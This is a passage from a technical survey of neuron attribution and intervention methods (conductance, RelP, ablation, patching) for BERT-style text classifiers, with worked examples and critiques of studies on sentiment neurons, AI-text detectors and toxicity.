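Their method, conductance, applies integrated gradients to the path from a baseline input b to the real input x and measures how much of the change in the margin passes through a neuron. For token k and neuron i, it is

cond_k,i = (x_k − b_k) · average along the path of (∂m/∂a_i · ∂a_i/∂x_k)

Adding the values for all tokens gives the neuron's total conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues found this slow to compute, but Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the total equals a simpler sum. The analyst divides the path into steps, runs the network at each one, and multiplies the slope there by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous step:

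cond_i ≈ sum over steps t of (∂m/∂a_i at t) · (a_i at t − a_i at t−1)

If the activation starts at zero on the baseline, this gives the correct totals of 1 and 0.1 for the two examples above.

When all of a network's information passes through a layer's neurons, their conductances add up to the change in the margin from baseline to input. In BERT, the residual stream also carries information around the feed-forward neurons, so their conductances in any one layer account for only part of that change.

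On "not good", with an empty passage as the baseline, conductance gives a number for each combination of token and neuron:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 | Total for token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| "good" | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total for neuron | +2 | −4 | 0 | −2 |

The right-hand column shows the integrated-gradients attributions for the tokens alone. A token map based on it would colour "not" and leave "good" blank, without showing that "good" adds 2 through a1 and subtracts 2 through a2.

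Dhamdhere and colleagues applied conductance to a convolutional sentiment classifier with 256 filters. For the input "this is not good", they found three filters with high conductance that came mainly from "not good". They then ran about 4,000 film-review sentences through the network to see where else these filters had high conductance. The sentences they show include negations and expressions that weaken a claim, along with some errors.

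They also removed filters one at a time on 100 sentences and compared the change in the output with each method's scores. The average correlation was 0.88 for conductance, 0.99 for gradient × activation and 0.19 for raw activation. They call the 0.99 an artefact because removing a single filter is much like taking a gradient, but it still matters to someone who wants to predict the effect of removing one neuron. The result may depend on the network being shallow, with few layers between its filters and the output.

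*Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies the faster version of conductance to a cross-encoder, a transformer that reads a search query and a document together and scores how well they match. A cross-encoder is close to a BERT classifier in design, so the method should need little adaptation.

### Integrating over a neuron's activation

Conductance varies the input. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, instead kept the input fixed and varied the activation. They studied how BERT-base fills the blank in sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored the feed-forward neurons at the blank's position:

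score_i = a_i · (average of ∂P/∂a_i as the activation goes from 0 to a_i)

P is the probability of the correct word. They approximated the average with 20 steps. For a classifier, the analyst would replace P with the margin and could score neurons at any position.

If only neuron i changes, the integral equals P with the neuron at its normal activation minus P with the neuron set to zero. One extra forward pass would give the same number without gradients.

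The formula in the paper changes one neuron at a time, but Dai and colleagues' software probably scaled many neurons together. They reported a running time of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, whereas separate calculations for 36,864 neurons, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would require over 6 million gradients. If the neurons were scaled together, each score is the neuron's share of a joint effect, not the effect of removing that neuron.

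For each prompt, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above 20 percent of the highest score. They then discarded any that did not recur across most prompts for the same fact, leaving about four neurons per fact. Setting these to zero lowered the correct word's probability by 29 percent on average. Setting neurons chosen by raw activation to zero lowered it by only 1.5 percent. Two facts about different relations also shared about half of these high-activation neurons, which suggests that many are active whatever the sentence says.

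The method has an advantage in this test because it scores neurons by the effect of moving their activations towards zero. Even so, the gap between 29 and 1.5 percent is strong evidence against ranking BERT's neurons by activation. The same filtering could work for a classifier, with several paraphrases of a review in place of the prompts.

### RelP

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass but changes the slopes that the pass uses. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, treat some of the quantities recorded during the forward pass as constants:

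- in layer normalisation, the standard deviation s
- in attention, the weights that determine how much each position contributes
- in GELU, which multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1, the factor Φ(z)

The forward pass and the verdict stay the same. The backward pass then gives a coefficient ρ_i in place of the ordinary slope, and the score is

score_i = (a_i − a_i′) · ρ_i

where a_i′ is the neuron's activation on a second passage. Arora and colleagues also use a version with a_i′ = 0, which needs no second passage.

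For GELU, RelP uses the same straight line through the origin as DecompX. At GELU's lowest point, where z is about −0.75, the true slope is zero, so an ordinary gradient passes nothing back through that neuron. RelP uses a slope of about 0.23 there, which is less accurate than the gradient for a tiny change but can be more accurate for a large one.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested the scores on prompts that ask a language model who received an object. Their reference was activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its value from a second prompt and reruns the model. For feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the patching results was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for the usual gradient estimate. The improvement for attention outputs was smaller.

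That comparison scored whole blocks, but Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. A later section compares their results with those for learned features. Neither study included BERT, and using RelP there would require choosing another rule for the pooler's tanh. Like DecompX, RelP leaves out effects on the attention weights, so a neuron's score doesn't include its influence on which words CLS attends to.

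### Choosing a baseline

Every contribution is a comparison with some other value of the neuron, and the methods differ in what that value is.

| Method | Baseline | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | activation of zero | one forward pass |
| Gradient × activation | activation of zero | one forward and one backward pass |
| Conductance | activation on a baseline input, such as zero vectors | one forward and one backward pass per step |
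| Integration over activations | activation of zero | one forward and one backward pass per step, for each group of neurons scaled together |
| RelP | activation of zero or on a second passage | one forward pass per passage and one backward pass |

In the invented classifier, an empty passage sets all three neurons to zero, so the methods agree on contributions of +2, −4 and 0. If the baseline is "good" instead, a1 does not change, a2 rises from 0 to 1 and a3 rises from 0 to 5. The contributions become 0, −4 and 0, which add up to −4, the change in the margin from +2 to −2. They now explain why "not good" gets a different verdict from "good".

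Zero is often a poor baseline for a BERT neuron. If a neuron's activation averages 1.9 across all reviews and is 2 on this one, a zero baseline credits it with the full 2, even though most of that activation isn't specific to this review. Using the average as a_i′ would leave only 0.1.

### Saturation and interaction

A gradient score predicts what would happen if the margin kept changing at its current rate while the activation moved to its baseline value. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error in this prediction. For a single neuron whose activation changes by δ,

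change in m = slope · δ + ½ · curvature · δ² + remainder

The gradient estimate is the first term. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second term by the size of the first to get a reliability score. A score well below 1 means the estimate is probably sound, while a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate.

In tests on three model families, the curvature came mainly from the network after the neuron, not from the neuron's own activation function. The whole network's curvature was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimate with the activation function's curvature made it worse. Adding the second term for the whole network takes about three times as much compute as a single backward pass.

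Layer normalisation may not be the main cause of the curvature. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes poor gradient estimates in the residual stream to layer normalisation, but Baroni and colleagues found no significant improvement in such estimates after removing it from GPT-2.

The reliability score can miss severe saturation. In the example with m = min(a, 1), the slope and curvature are both zero at a = 2, so the second term adds nothing and the ratio is undefined. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version recalculates both terms at intermediate points, so it can detect the change at lower values of a.

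Interaction between neurons causes a different problem, because no single number per neuron can describe it. Suppose two neurons, p and q, both have an activation of 1. In one network, either neuron is enough to add 3 to the margin, while in another, both are needed to add 3.

| Part of the margin | Gradient × activation, each | Integration over both together, each | Fall if one is removed | Fall if both are removed |
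|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3·min(p + q, 1) | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| 3·ReLU(p + q − 1) | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |

Integration gives p and q the same scores in both networks, even though removing one of them has no effect in the first network and removes the whole contribution in the second. Gradient × activation correctly predicts the effect of removing one neuron, but adding its scores to predict the effect of removing both gives a fall of 0 in the first network and 6 in the second.

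Shrikumar and colleagues found that integration did not improve estimates of the effect of groups of neurons in a classifier of handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they reset the 10 percent of neurons whose activations differed most from those on a blank image. The summed conductances differed from the real change in the output by about as much as the summed gradient scores did, and using 100 integration steps instead of 10 made almost no difference. They warn that gradient scores may be less accurate elsewhere because of saturation.

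These scores are therefore best used to decide which neurons to test. Removing each of BERT-base's activations separately would take hundreds of thousands of forward passes, even for a 20-token passage. A shortlist of 50 takes 50 passes, plus another 1,225 to remove every pair.

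## Testing a neuron by changing its activation

A contribution score predicts how the margin would change if a neuron's activation were different. An analyst can check the prediction by running the classifier on the passage with a hook that replaces the activation with another value. The remaining layers then compute a new margin.

### Four ways to change an activation

Zero ablation replaces the activation with zero. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) writes it as a_j ← 0 for every neuron j in a chosen set, with the layer's other neurons unchanged. Zeroing neuron j removes the term a_j·c_j from the block's output. The analyst also has to decide whether to zero the neuron at one position or throughout the passage.

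Mean ablation replaces the activation with the neuron's average over a set of reference passages. Activation patching replaces it with the neuron's value on another passage, such as the same sentence with "very" in place of "not". Scaling multiplies the activation by a factor α.

The table shows each change applied to the invented classifier from the first section, whose margin is 2·a1 − 4·a2 + 0·a3. The margin for "not good" is −2. The averages weight the classifier's four inputs equally.

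| Change on "not good" | New a2 | Margin if only a2 changes | New a3 | Margin if only a3 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Mean ablation | 0.25 | +1 | 2.5 | −2 |
| Patching from "good" | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Scaling by 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | −2 |

A neuron is necessary for a verdict if removing its signal changes the verdict. Zero ablation, mean ablation and patching all show that a2 is necessary for the negative verdict on "not good" and that a3 is not. A neuron that is not necessary may still have contributed to the verdict, because other neurons may carry the same signal.

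The replacement value can change the test's result. Zero ablation, like a zero baseline, works poorly for a neuron whose activation hardly varies between reviews, because later layers normally receive that nearly constant amount and may behave oddly without it. Mean ablation keeps that amount, but the mean depends on which reference passages are used. If three-quarters of them were "not good", the average of a2 would be 0.75 and the margin would rise only to −1, so the verdict would stay negative and the analyst would wrongly conclude that a2 was unnecessary. The average can also be a value that the neuron never takes, such as 0.25 for a2.

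Patching avoids such values, but the patched activation reflects every difference between the two passages that affects that neuron. The passages should therefore differ only in the property being tested. They should also have the same number of tokens, so that each activation has a counterpart at the same position.

To test whether a neuron is sufficient, the analyst patches in the other direction. Copying a2 = 1 from "not good" into the run on "good" lowers the margin from +2 to −2, so a2 is sufficient to make "good" negative. Copying a3 = 5 leaves the margin at +2. Sufficiency depends on the receiving passage. In a review with a margin of +6, the same contribution of −4 would leave the verdict positive. Reporting the change in the margin is therefore better than reporting only whether the verdict flipped.

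Scaling an activation is a graded test of necessity. On "not good", multiplying a2 by a factor α gives a margin of 2 − 4α, so the verdict becomes positive once α falls below 0.5. Factors above 1 amplify the neuron, so doubling a2 lowers the margin to −6. Scaling cannot show that a2 is sufficient to make "good" negative, because a2 is zero on that input and remains zero under any factor.

### Controls

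Removing any 20 neurons changes the margin a little, so the analyst needs to compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size. Testing a few hundred random sets, rather than just one, shows how much the effect varies and how often removing a random set changes the margin as much as removing the chosen one.

Random sets can still be too weak a control. If the chosen neurons are strongly active and most random ones are nearly inactive, removing the chosen set changes the residual stream more, whatever the neurons represent. The comparison neurons should therefore have similar activations on the same passages, come from the same layers, and have output columns of similar length. In the invented classifier, a3 is an even stricter control for a2 because it is five times as active, yet zeroing it has no effect.

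The analyst should also use one set of passages to choose which neurons to remove and how many, and another to measure the effect. If an analyst tries removing every number of neurons from 1 to 50 and reports the best accuracy, some of the apparent gain will be luck.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim about a single neuron in text classification comes from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews. They then kept this network fixed and trained a simple classifier on its final state to judge the sentiment of other reviews. One unit, which was an LSTM cell rather than a feed-forward neuron, had values that formed two well-separated groups on IMDb film reviews, one for positive reviews and one for negative.

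A threshold on this unit alone gave 92.30 percent accuracy on IMDb, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that the unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment. They also fixed the unit's value throughout generation. At 1, the network wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote negative ones, although some of these included positive sentences. This second experiment is evidence that the unit is sufficient to steer the text the network writes, but neither experiment tests whether the unit is necessary.

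In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit and retrained the sentiment classifier. They used the original network and four datasets: SST and MR (short film reviews), CR (product reviews), and IMDb. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Units available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
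| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the sentiment unit and retraining the classifier lowered the score by at most 0.66 points, so the other units also contain nearly all the information needed for classification. But the retrained classifier could give more weight to units that the old one had used less, so the result does not show that the old classifier would have done nearly as well without the sentiment unit. To test that, Donnelly and Roegiest would have had to keep the old weights and fix the unit at its average value.

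They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on a random set of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment unit on SST. This supports their claim that information about sentiment is spread across units, but it compares 100 units with one. They made a fairer comparison by testing every unit alone, and a few others came close to the sentiment unit.

One of their results shows why held-out data matters. They removed each of the 4,096 units in turn and found one whose removal raised accuracy on SST from 91.76 to 92.15 percent. They suggest that some units hinder the classifier. Chance could also explain the gain, since 0.39 points is small for the best of 4,096 attempts. It could also explain why removing several apparently harmful units together brought no substantial improvement.

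### Letting people choose which features to disable

Analysts can also use labels to decide which parts of a classifier to switch off. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) tested this on convolutional classifiers with 30 features each, where a feature is the max-pooled score of one filter. For each feature, they made a word cloud of the phrases that max-pooling had selected from the training texts. For each cloud, ten crowd workers judged which class it fitted, if any.

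If the workers' answer differed from the class that the feature's output weights supported, the researchers disabled the feature by fixing those weights at zero. They then retrained the remaining output weights on the original data. As with the sentiment unit, the results measure how well a classifier can do without the features, not how much the original classifier relied on them.

The researchers first tested whether the workers' judgements were related to the features' importance. They trained classifiers on just 500 Yelp reviews, so that some features would be poor, and sorted the 30 features into three groups of ten by the workers' scores. Disabling the ten best features lowered the F1 score most, disabling the middle ten lowered it less, and disabling the worst ten raised it slightly. Because the groups are the same size, each serves as a control for the others. On Amazon product categories,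 however, even disabling the worst ten features lowered F1 slightly.

The researchers then used the method to reduce gender bias in a classifier that read short biographies and decided whether each person was a surgeon or a nurse. Such classifiers often misjudge female surgeons and male nurses. Based on the workers' answers, the researchers removed about 11 of the 30 features. A measure of gender inequality in false-positive rates fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false-negative rates fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

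On a classifier for abusive language, the same procedure increased the bias. Many features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The workers had correctly judged these phrases to be abusive, so a person can label a feature correctly without predicting the effect of disabling it. One annotator then disabled every feature whose phrases mentioned gender, 18 of the 30 on average. This reduced three of the four bias measures across two test sets and left the fourth about the same, but lowered the F1 score by 4 percent on one test set and 1 percent on the other.

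The gains were clearest where training texts contained accidental clues. A classifier that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts had learned to recognise the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Gregg. Disabling about 14 features lowered its F1 score on similar posts from 0.853 to 0.828 but raised it from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about religion, where those names were no help. Both changes are consistent with the disabled features having tracked the names.

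Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues mention two obstacles to using the method on BERT. BERT-base has 768 features just before its output layer, which is a lot for people to judge, and a single feature may detect both useful and harmful patterns. Applying the method to the feed-forward neurons would take even more work.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to deal with mixed features. The paper studies hidden-state coordinates in fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 and in a pretrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Masking the coordinates most associated with one class also damaged predictions for other classes. In GPT-2, more than 60 percent of the coordinates in the top 30 percent by activation for positive IMDb reviews were also in the top 30 percent for negative reviews. Two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30 percent.

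Their alternative is to mask a coordinate only when its value falls in a range typical of the target class:

[μ − τ·σ, μ + τ·σ]

Here μ and σ are the coordinate's average and standard deviation on passages of that class, and τ sets the width of the range. Limiting the intervention to this range reduced the damage to other classes by up to 25 percentage points compared with masking the coordinate altogether. The method can work well only if the classes have different ranges, and Haider and colleagues found that these ranges overlapped considerably in GPT-2's early layers.

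### Information that the model does not use

A probe can rank neurons by how well they reveal some property of the text, but the model may not use the neurons it ranks highest. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this mainly on multilingual BERT that had not been fine-tuned. They ranked the 768 hidden-state coordinates after layers 2, 7 and 12 by how much they revealed about a word's grammatical properties, such as tense, number and gender.

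They compared three rankings of coordinates. One uses the weights of a linear probe. Another assumes that each coordinate follows a bell curve and repeatedly adds the coordinate that most improves a probe based on this assumption. The third uses no probe. It calculates each coordinate's average value for words with each label, such as masculine and feminine, and puts the coordinates with the largest differences first.

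They also tried each ranking in reverse, along with a random order. A good probe could make up for a bad ranking. In some cases, the bell-curve probe did better with randomly ordered coordinates, or even with the supposedly worst ones, than the linear probe did with its own top choices. The bell-curve probe was also better at memorising labels the researchers had assigned to words at random, which suggests that part of its accuracy came from memory. Probe accuracy is therefore an unreliable way to compare rankings, and whether the model uses the information is a separate question.

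To answer that question, Antverg and Belinkov changed the top coordinates and let BERT's remaining layers predict the word. Zeroing had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, they could zero about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the output. They therefore tried shifting each coordinate towards its average for another label:

new h_i = h_i + α_i·(average for the new label − average for the old label)

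The factor α_i was 8 for the top-ranked coordinate and fell towards 0 for lower-ranked ones. A change counted as a success if BERT predicted the same word with a different value of the property, such as "made" instead of "makes".

One experiment on Spanish gender in layer 2 of BERT changed the 50 coordinates with the largest differences between averages. Zeroing them produced errors in 1 percent of predictions and no successes. Shifting them produced errors in 49 percent, and successes made up 37 percent of all predictions. This is probably because zeroing only removes evidence of gender, which BERT can still find elsewhere, while shifting adds evidence for the wrong gender. An analyst should therefore also try patching a neuron that appears irrelevant under zero ablation before ruling it out.

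The bell-curve ranking did best in probing with small sets of coordinates but generally did worst in this test. The ranking without a probe usually did best, and Antverg and Belinkov conclude that it tends to select coordinates that the model uses. But the test gives that ranking an advantage, because the ranking selects the coordinates with the largest differences between averages and the test moves each coordinate in proportion to the same difference. A factor of 8 may also push coordinates well outside their normal range. Stronger evidence comes from shifting the 50 coordinates at the bottom of each ranking by the same rule. This had no effect, so the result depends on which coordinates are moved.

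### Confounding neurons in a detector of AI text

Borile and Abrate (2025), in *How to Generalize the Detection of AI-Generated Text*, applied zero ablation to feed-forward neurons in a BERT classifier fine-tuned to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Such detectors are often over 99 percent accurate on texts like those they were trained on but much less accurate on other texts. Borile and Abrate suspected that some neurons, which they call confounding neurons, respond to the topics of the training texts instead of to signs of who wrote them.

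They fine-tuned BERT-base on student essays about two topics, car-free cities and distance learning, from a collection called DAIGT. They then looked for confounding neurons in four steps:

1. Use TF-IDF to find five keywords for each topic, such as "car" and "usage", within the human essays and within the machine-written ones.
2. Give each of the 36,864 feed-forward neurons a score for its response at the keywords.
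3. Rank the neurons separately for human and machine-written essays, and keep those near the top of both lists.
4. Set the highest-ranked neurons to zero on every text, adding one at a time up to 50, without any retraining.

The third step is meant to spare neurons that help with detection. A neuron that responds to "car" only in machine-written essays might carry information about the author, while one that responds to it in both human-written and machine-written essays is more likely to track the topic.

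Borile and Abrate tried two ways of scoring neurons. One is integrated gradients over the neuron's activation, which Dai and colleagues used for facts in BERT, but with 5 steps instead of 20. The other is average precision, which measures how well the neuron's activation at a keyword predicts the essay's topic. They read each neuron before GELU, but zeroing it there has the same effect as zeroing it afterwards, because GELU maps zero to zero.

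The table gives the results for the integrated-gradients ranking, with gains in percentage points. The last column gives the average and standard deviation over five repetitions with new random seeds, which covered three of the test sets.

| Test set | Accuracy after suppression | Gain | Average gain over five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAIGT essays on other topics | 0.95 | 1.7 | 1.96 ± 0.44 |
| HC3 answers to questions | 0.83 | 6.9 | 5.20 ± 2.84 |
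| XSum news articles | 0.89 | 3.0 | 4.00 ± 2.68 |
| M4, including Wikipedia and arXiv texts | 0.66 | 3.4 | not reported |
| Ghostbuster essays, news and fiction | 0.76 | 2.1 | not reported |

The paper is inconsistent about which test set gained the most accuracy. Borile and Abrate write in the text that accuracy rose by up to 7 percent on the other DAIGT essays and 3 percent on texts from other sources, but the graph, summary table and repeated runs all show the largest gain on HC3. The sentence in the text is probably a slip, since accuracy on the DAIGT essays rose only from about 93 to 95 percent. The paper is also unclear about how many neurons the gain required. According to the graph's caption, as few as 20 were enough, but the summary table lists 50 for the same experiment.

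#### How strong is the evidence?

The ranking used only training essays, so the test sets did not influence which neurons came first. But Borile and Abrate give no rule for using validation data to choose how many neurons to remove. They plot test accuracy after every removal, and someone who picks the best point on that curve has used the test set to choose the number. The average gains over five runs are positive, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole effect, but they don't show what gain a user would get after choosing the number in advance. To find out, one could choose the number on HC3 and measure the gain on the other sets.

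Borile and Abrate also suppressed random neurons and found little change. They do not report matching the random neurons to the chosen ones by layer or activation size, and the chosen neurons were mostly in early layers, where a disturbance passes through more of the network. Random neurons from the same layers with similar activations at the keywords would be a better control.

The gain could also come from a general shift in the margin. If the detector labels too many unfamiliar texts as machine-written, any change that pushes every margin towards "human" may raise accuracy, even if it has nothing to do with topics. Changing the detector's decision threshold would do the same. Borile and Abrate could test this with a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as how often the detector scores a machine-written text higher than a human one.

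A two-dimensional map of the final CLS vectors provides separate evidence about topics. Texts on the same topic formed clusters, which merged after only two neurons were suppressed. Such maps distort distances, so it would be better to train a probe to identify the topic before and after suppression.

#### Early and late layers

Borile and Abrate compared the top 50 confounding neurons with 50 "detection neurons", which they found by applying the same score at the CLS token instead of at the keywords. The confounding neurons were mostly in early layers, and the detection neurons were almost all in the final ones. Borile and Abrate suggest that BERT identifies the topic in early layers and passes it to later ones.

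The choice of positions may explain part of this split. Last-layer activations can affect the verdict only at CLS, so a gradient score would tend to find keyword neurons in early layers and CLS neurons in late ones, even if topic and authorship were spread evenly through the network. The average-precision score, which does not use gradients, gave a similar split, and this supports the researchers' interpretation. But they also computed that score at different positions for the two groups, so the comparison still does not separate a neuron's role from the position at which they measured it.

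Suppressing the 50 detection neurons lowered accuracy by only 1.0 to 1.7 points on the three test sets. The detector therefore mostly doesn't need these neurons, even though they may be the ones most closely associated with its verdict.

#### When suppression hurts

The procedure can fail if the keywords reveal the label. Many collections have no topic labels, so Borile and Abrate also used a standard algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together. Some of the resulting groups matched a single essay topic and contained a balanced mix of human and machine-written texts. With a pair of these groups, suppression raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points. Other groups split one topic almost perfectly into human and machine-written essays. Neurons that responded to the keywords of these groups carried information about the author, and suppressing them lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on DAIGT,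 5.2 on HC3 and 4.1 on XSum. (The paper's text has the two graphs the wrong way round, but the summary table confirms which case hurt.)

This failure is evidence that the effect depends on what the neurons encode. If zeroing 50 early neurons always helped, the topic explanation would be much weaker.

Results were mixed with other training data and with RoBERTa. With essays on four topics instead of two, the gains were 1.3 points on DAIGT and 3.5 on both HC3 and XSum. When Borile and Abrate trained the detector on HC3, the gain was 4.1 points on other HC3 topics, but accuracy hardly changed on essays and news. A RoBERTa detector trained on the essays gained about 6 points on M4 and almost nothing on HC3, where the BERT detector had gained most.

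#### Removing 30 percent of the neurons

With the average-precision ranking, Borile and Abrate could suppress about 10,000 neurons, which they describe as 30 percent of the total (10,000 would be 27 percent). Accuracy rose by 2.0 points on DAIGT and 6.1 on both HC3 and XSum. Unlike the integrated-gradients ranking, this ranking did not reveal single neurons whose removal caused a sudden jump.

High average precision may be weak evidence here that the detector uses a neuron. Almost half of the neurons predicted the topic well, but at keywords such as "car", which already identify the topic. Any neuron that responds differently to "car" and "school" can score highly, even if the detector doesn't use that difference. Antverg and Belinkov describe the same problem, which here affects feed-forward neurons in a fine-tuned classifier.

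The experiment shows that the detector did not need these 10,000 neurons for its accuracy, but they were not necessarily harmful. Removing 10,000 random neurons might have had a similar effect, and Borile and Abrate describe a random comparison only for sets of up to 50 neurons.

A change in accuracy also doesn't show how individual verdicts changed. If accuracy rises by 7 points, suppression may have corrected 7 verdicts in every 100, or corrected 12 and made 5 others wrong. To explain why the detector called a particular student's essay machine-written, an analyst would have to suppress the neurons on that essay and compare the change in its margin with the change from suppressing matched random sets of neurons.

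### Toxicity in models that write text

Several recent studies change activations linked to toxicity in language models that generate text. Their results do not transfer directly to a toxicity classifier, because they measure the toxicity of newly generated text rather than a classifier's margin on existing text. The studies do show that results can depend heavily on which component researchers change and how they measure the effect.

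Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, studied five models of roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters. One of their methods finds the layers whose average activations differ most between toxic and neutral prompts, then multiplies the output of their feed-forward or attention blocks by a factor below 1. Another makes a small permanent change to the weights. Applied to feed-forward blocks, this second method reduced the share of responses that one safety classifier flagged by 6.4 points in TinyLlama and 5.6 points in Llama 3.2 3B.

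Editing attention blocks increased the share by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the edits made the models refuse more often and that the safety classifiers counted refusals as toxic. If so, misclassified refusals account for part of the increase. They used two classifiers for this reason and found that relying on one could underestimate toxicity.

Single neurons appear to be an unstable guide to toxicity in such models. *Redefining Experts* (2025) examined this on two toxicity datasets, Jigsaw and ToxiCN, and reports that features combined across a layer gave more robust signals than single neurons did. It also reports that manipulating neurons often damages a model's general language ability.

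Yang, Sondej and colleagues, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, estimated how much of DPO's effect on toxicity comes from the apparently toxic neurons. DPO trains a model to prefer some responses to others. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 Medium, these neurons accounted for only 2.5 to 24 percent of the effect. The rest came from shifts in activation across all the feed-forward neurons.

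## Why active, readable and causal neurons differ

Removing a neuron may leave the verdict on a passage unchanged, even if the neuron is strongly active on that passage and predicts the verdict well on others. The neuron may have no effect, like a3 in the first section's invented classifier, or other neurons may carry the same signal.

### Redundant neurons

Suppose that a2 in the invented classifier has an identical twin, a2′, with the same inputs and the same weight of −4:

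margin = 2·a1 − 4·a2 − 4·a2′ + 0·a3

| Change on "not good" | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| none | −6 | negative |
| remove a2 | −2 | negative |
| remove a2′ | −2 | negative |
| remove both | +2 | positive |

An analyst who removes one neuron at a time and checks only the verdict will conclude that neither twin neuron is necessary. The margin is more informative here because removing either twin raises it by 4. But if either twin alone could produce the full effect, removing just one wouldn't change the margin either.

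Each twin is still sufficient to make "good" negative, as a2 was on its own.

Removing neurons in pairs would reveal twins that carry the same signal, but BERT-base has about 680 million pairs of feed-forward neurons, and a signal may be spread over dozens of neurons. It takes fewer tests to group neurons whose activations rise and fall together and remove a whole group at once. A change in the verdict then shows only that something in the group matters, because the group may also include neurons such as a3, which fires on "not good" but has no effect on the verdict.

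### Patching the coordinates of a frozen BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald report a similar pattern in hidden-state coordinates. They ran pre-trained BERT-base without fine-tuning it and saved the CLS vector after each of the 12 layers. Linear probes trained on the resulting 9,216 numbers then gave the verdict on whether a text was human-written or machine-written.

They trained separate probes for six text generators. For each generator, they used 3,750 machine-written and 3,750 human-written texts from RAID, a benchmark for detectors that includes news, reviews and Reddit posts.

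Training one probe with a penalty on the sum of its absolute weights drove most weights to exactly zero, and the coordinates with non-zero weights formed the selected set. Over 15 repetitions with different splits of the data, 45 to 62 coordinates per generator were selected at least 12 times. A new probe trained on these stable coordinates alone was 86.5 to 97.2 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for a probe trained on all 9,216 coordinates.

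Blicharz and Grunwald then used the probe on all 9,216 coordinates as a fixed classifier in two tests. In the patching test, they replaced the selected coordinates (53 to 92, depending on the repetition) of a human-written text with those of a machine-written text of the same kind, and counted how often the verdict flipped to "machine". They then patched in the opposite direction. In the ablation test, they replaced each selected coordinate with its average over the training texts.

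| Generator | Probe accuracy | Human texts flipped | Flipped by random sets | Machine texts flipped | Accuracy lost to mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 1.23% | 0.08% | 0.65% | 0.03 points |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 3.13% | 0.32% | 2.41% | 0.11 points |
| MPT-30B | 97.2% | 1.52% | 0.14% | 1.36% | 0.05 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 97.1% | 1.73% | 0.12% | 1.35% | 0.10 points |
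| LLaMA 2 Chat | 98.6% | 1.07% | 0.11% | 0.92% | 0.11 points |
| Cohere Command | 90.5% | 8.15% | 0.79% | 5.74% | 1.06 points |

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is "easy to inject, hard to erase". Patching flipped the verdict on 1.07 to 8.15 percent of the human-written texts, 10 to 16 times as many as patching random sets of the same number of neurons. For machine-written texts, it flipped 7 to 12 times as many as random patching did. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 points for five generators and by 1.06 points for Cohere Command.

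In one example, the probe gave a human-written news article a probability of 0.007 of being machine-written. Replacing 62 coordinates with those of a Cohere article raised this to 0.654, a rise of about 5.6 in the margin. The same round of patching flipped the verdict for only 47 of 750 texts.

#### What the edits test

Blicharz and Grunwald ran BERT once on each text, stored the CLS vectors, and changed the stored numbers before giving them to a linear probe. Changing a value in layer 3 therefore left the vectors in layers 4 to 12 the same, although they would have changed if BERT itself had run with the new value. The experiment tests which inputs matter to the probe and gives little evidence about how BERT computes.

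For a linear probe, anyone can calculate the effect of a patch from the weights w_i:

change in margin = sum of w_i · (new value of coordinate i − old value)

Blicharz and Grunwald selected coordinates that separate the two classes, so this sum will usually be larger for those coordinates than for random ones. Flip rates above the random rate are therefore unsurprising.

The difference between the patching and ablation results may have causes other than redundancy in BERT. Half the training texts were human-written and half machine-written, so a coordinate's average lies halfway between the two class averages. Mean ablation therefore moves a text's coordinates about half as far, on average, as a patch from the other class does. Both tests also count only verdicts, so an ablation that lowered every margin from 6 to 2 would not reduce accuracy, as with the twins.

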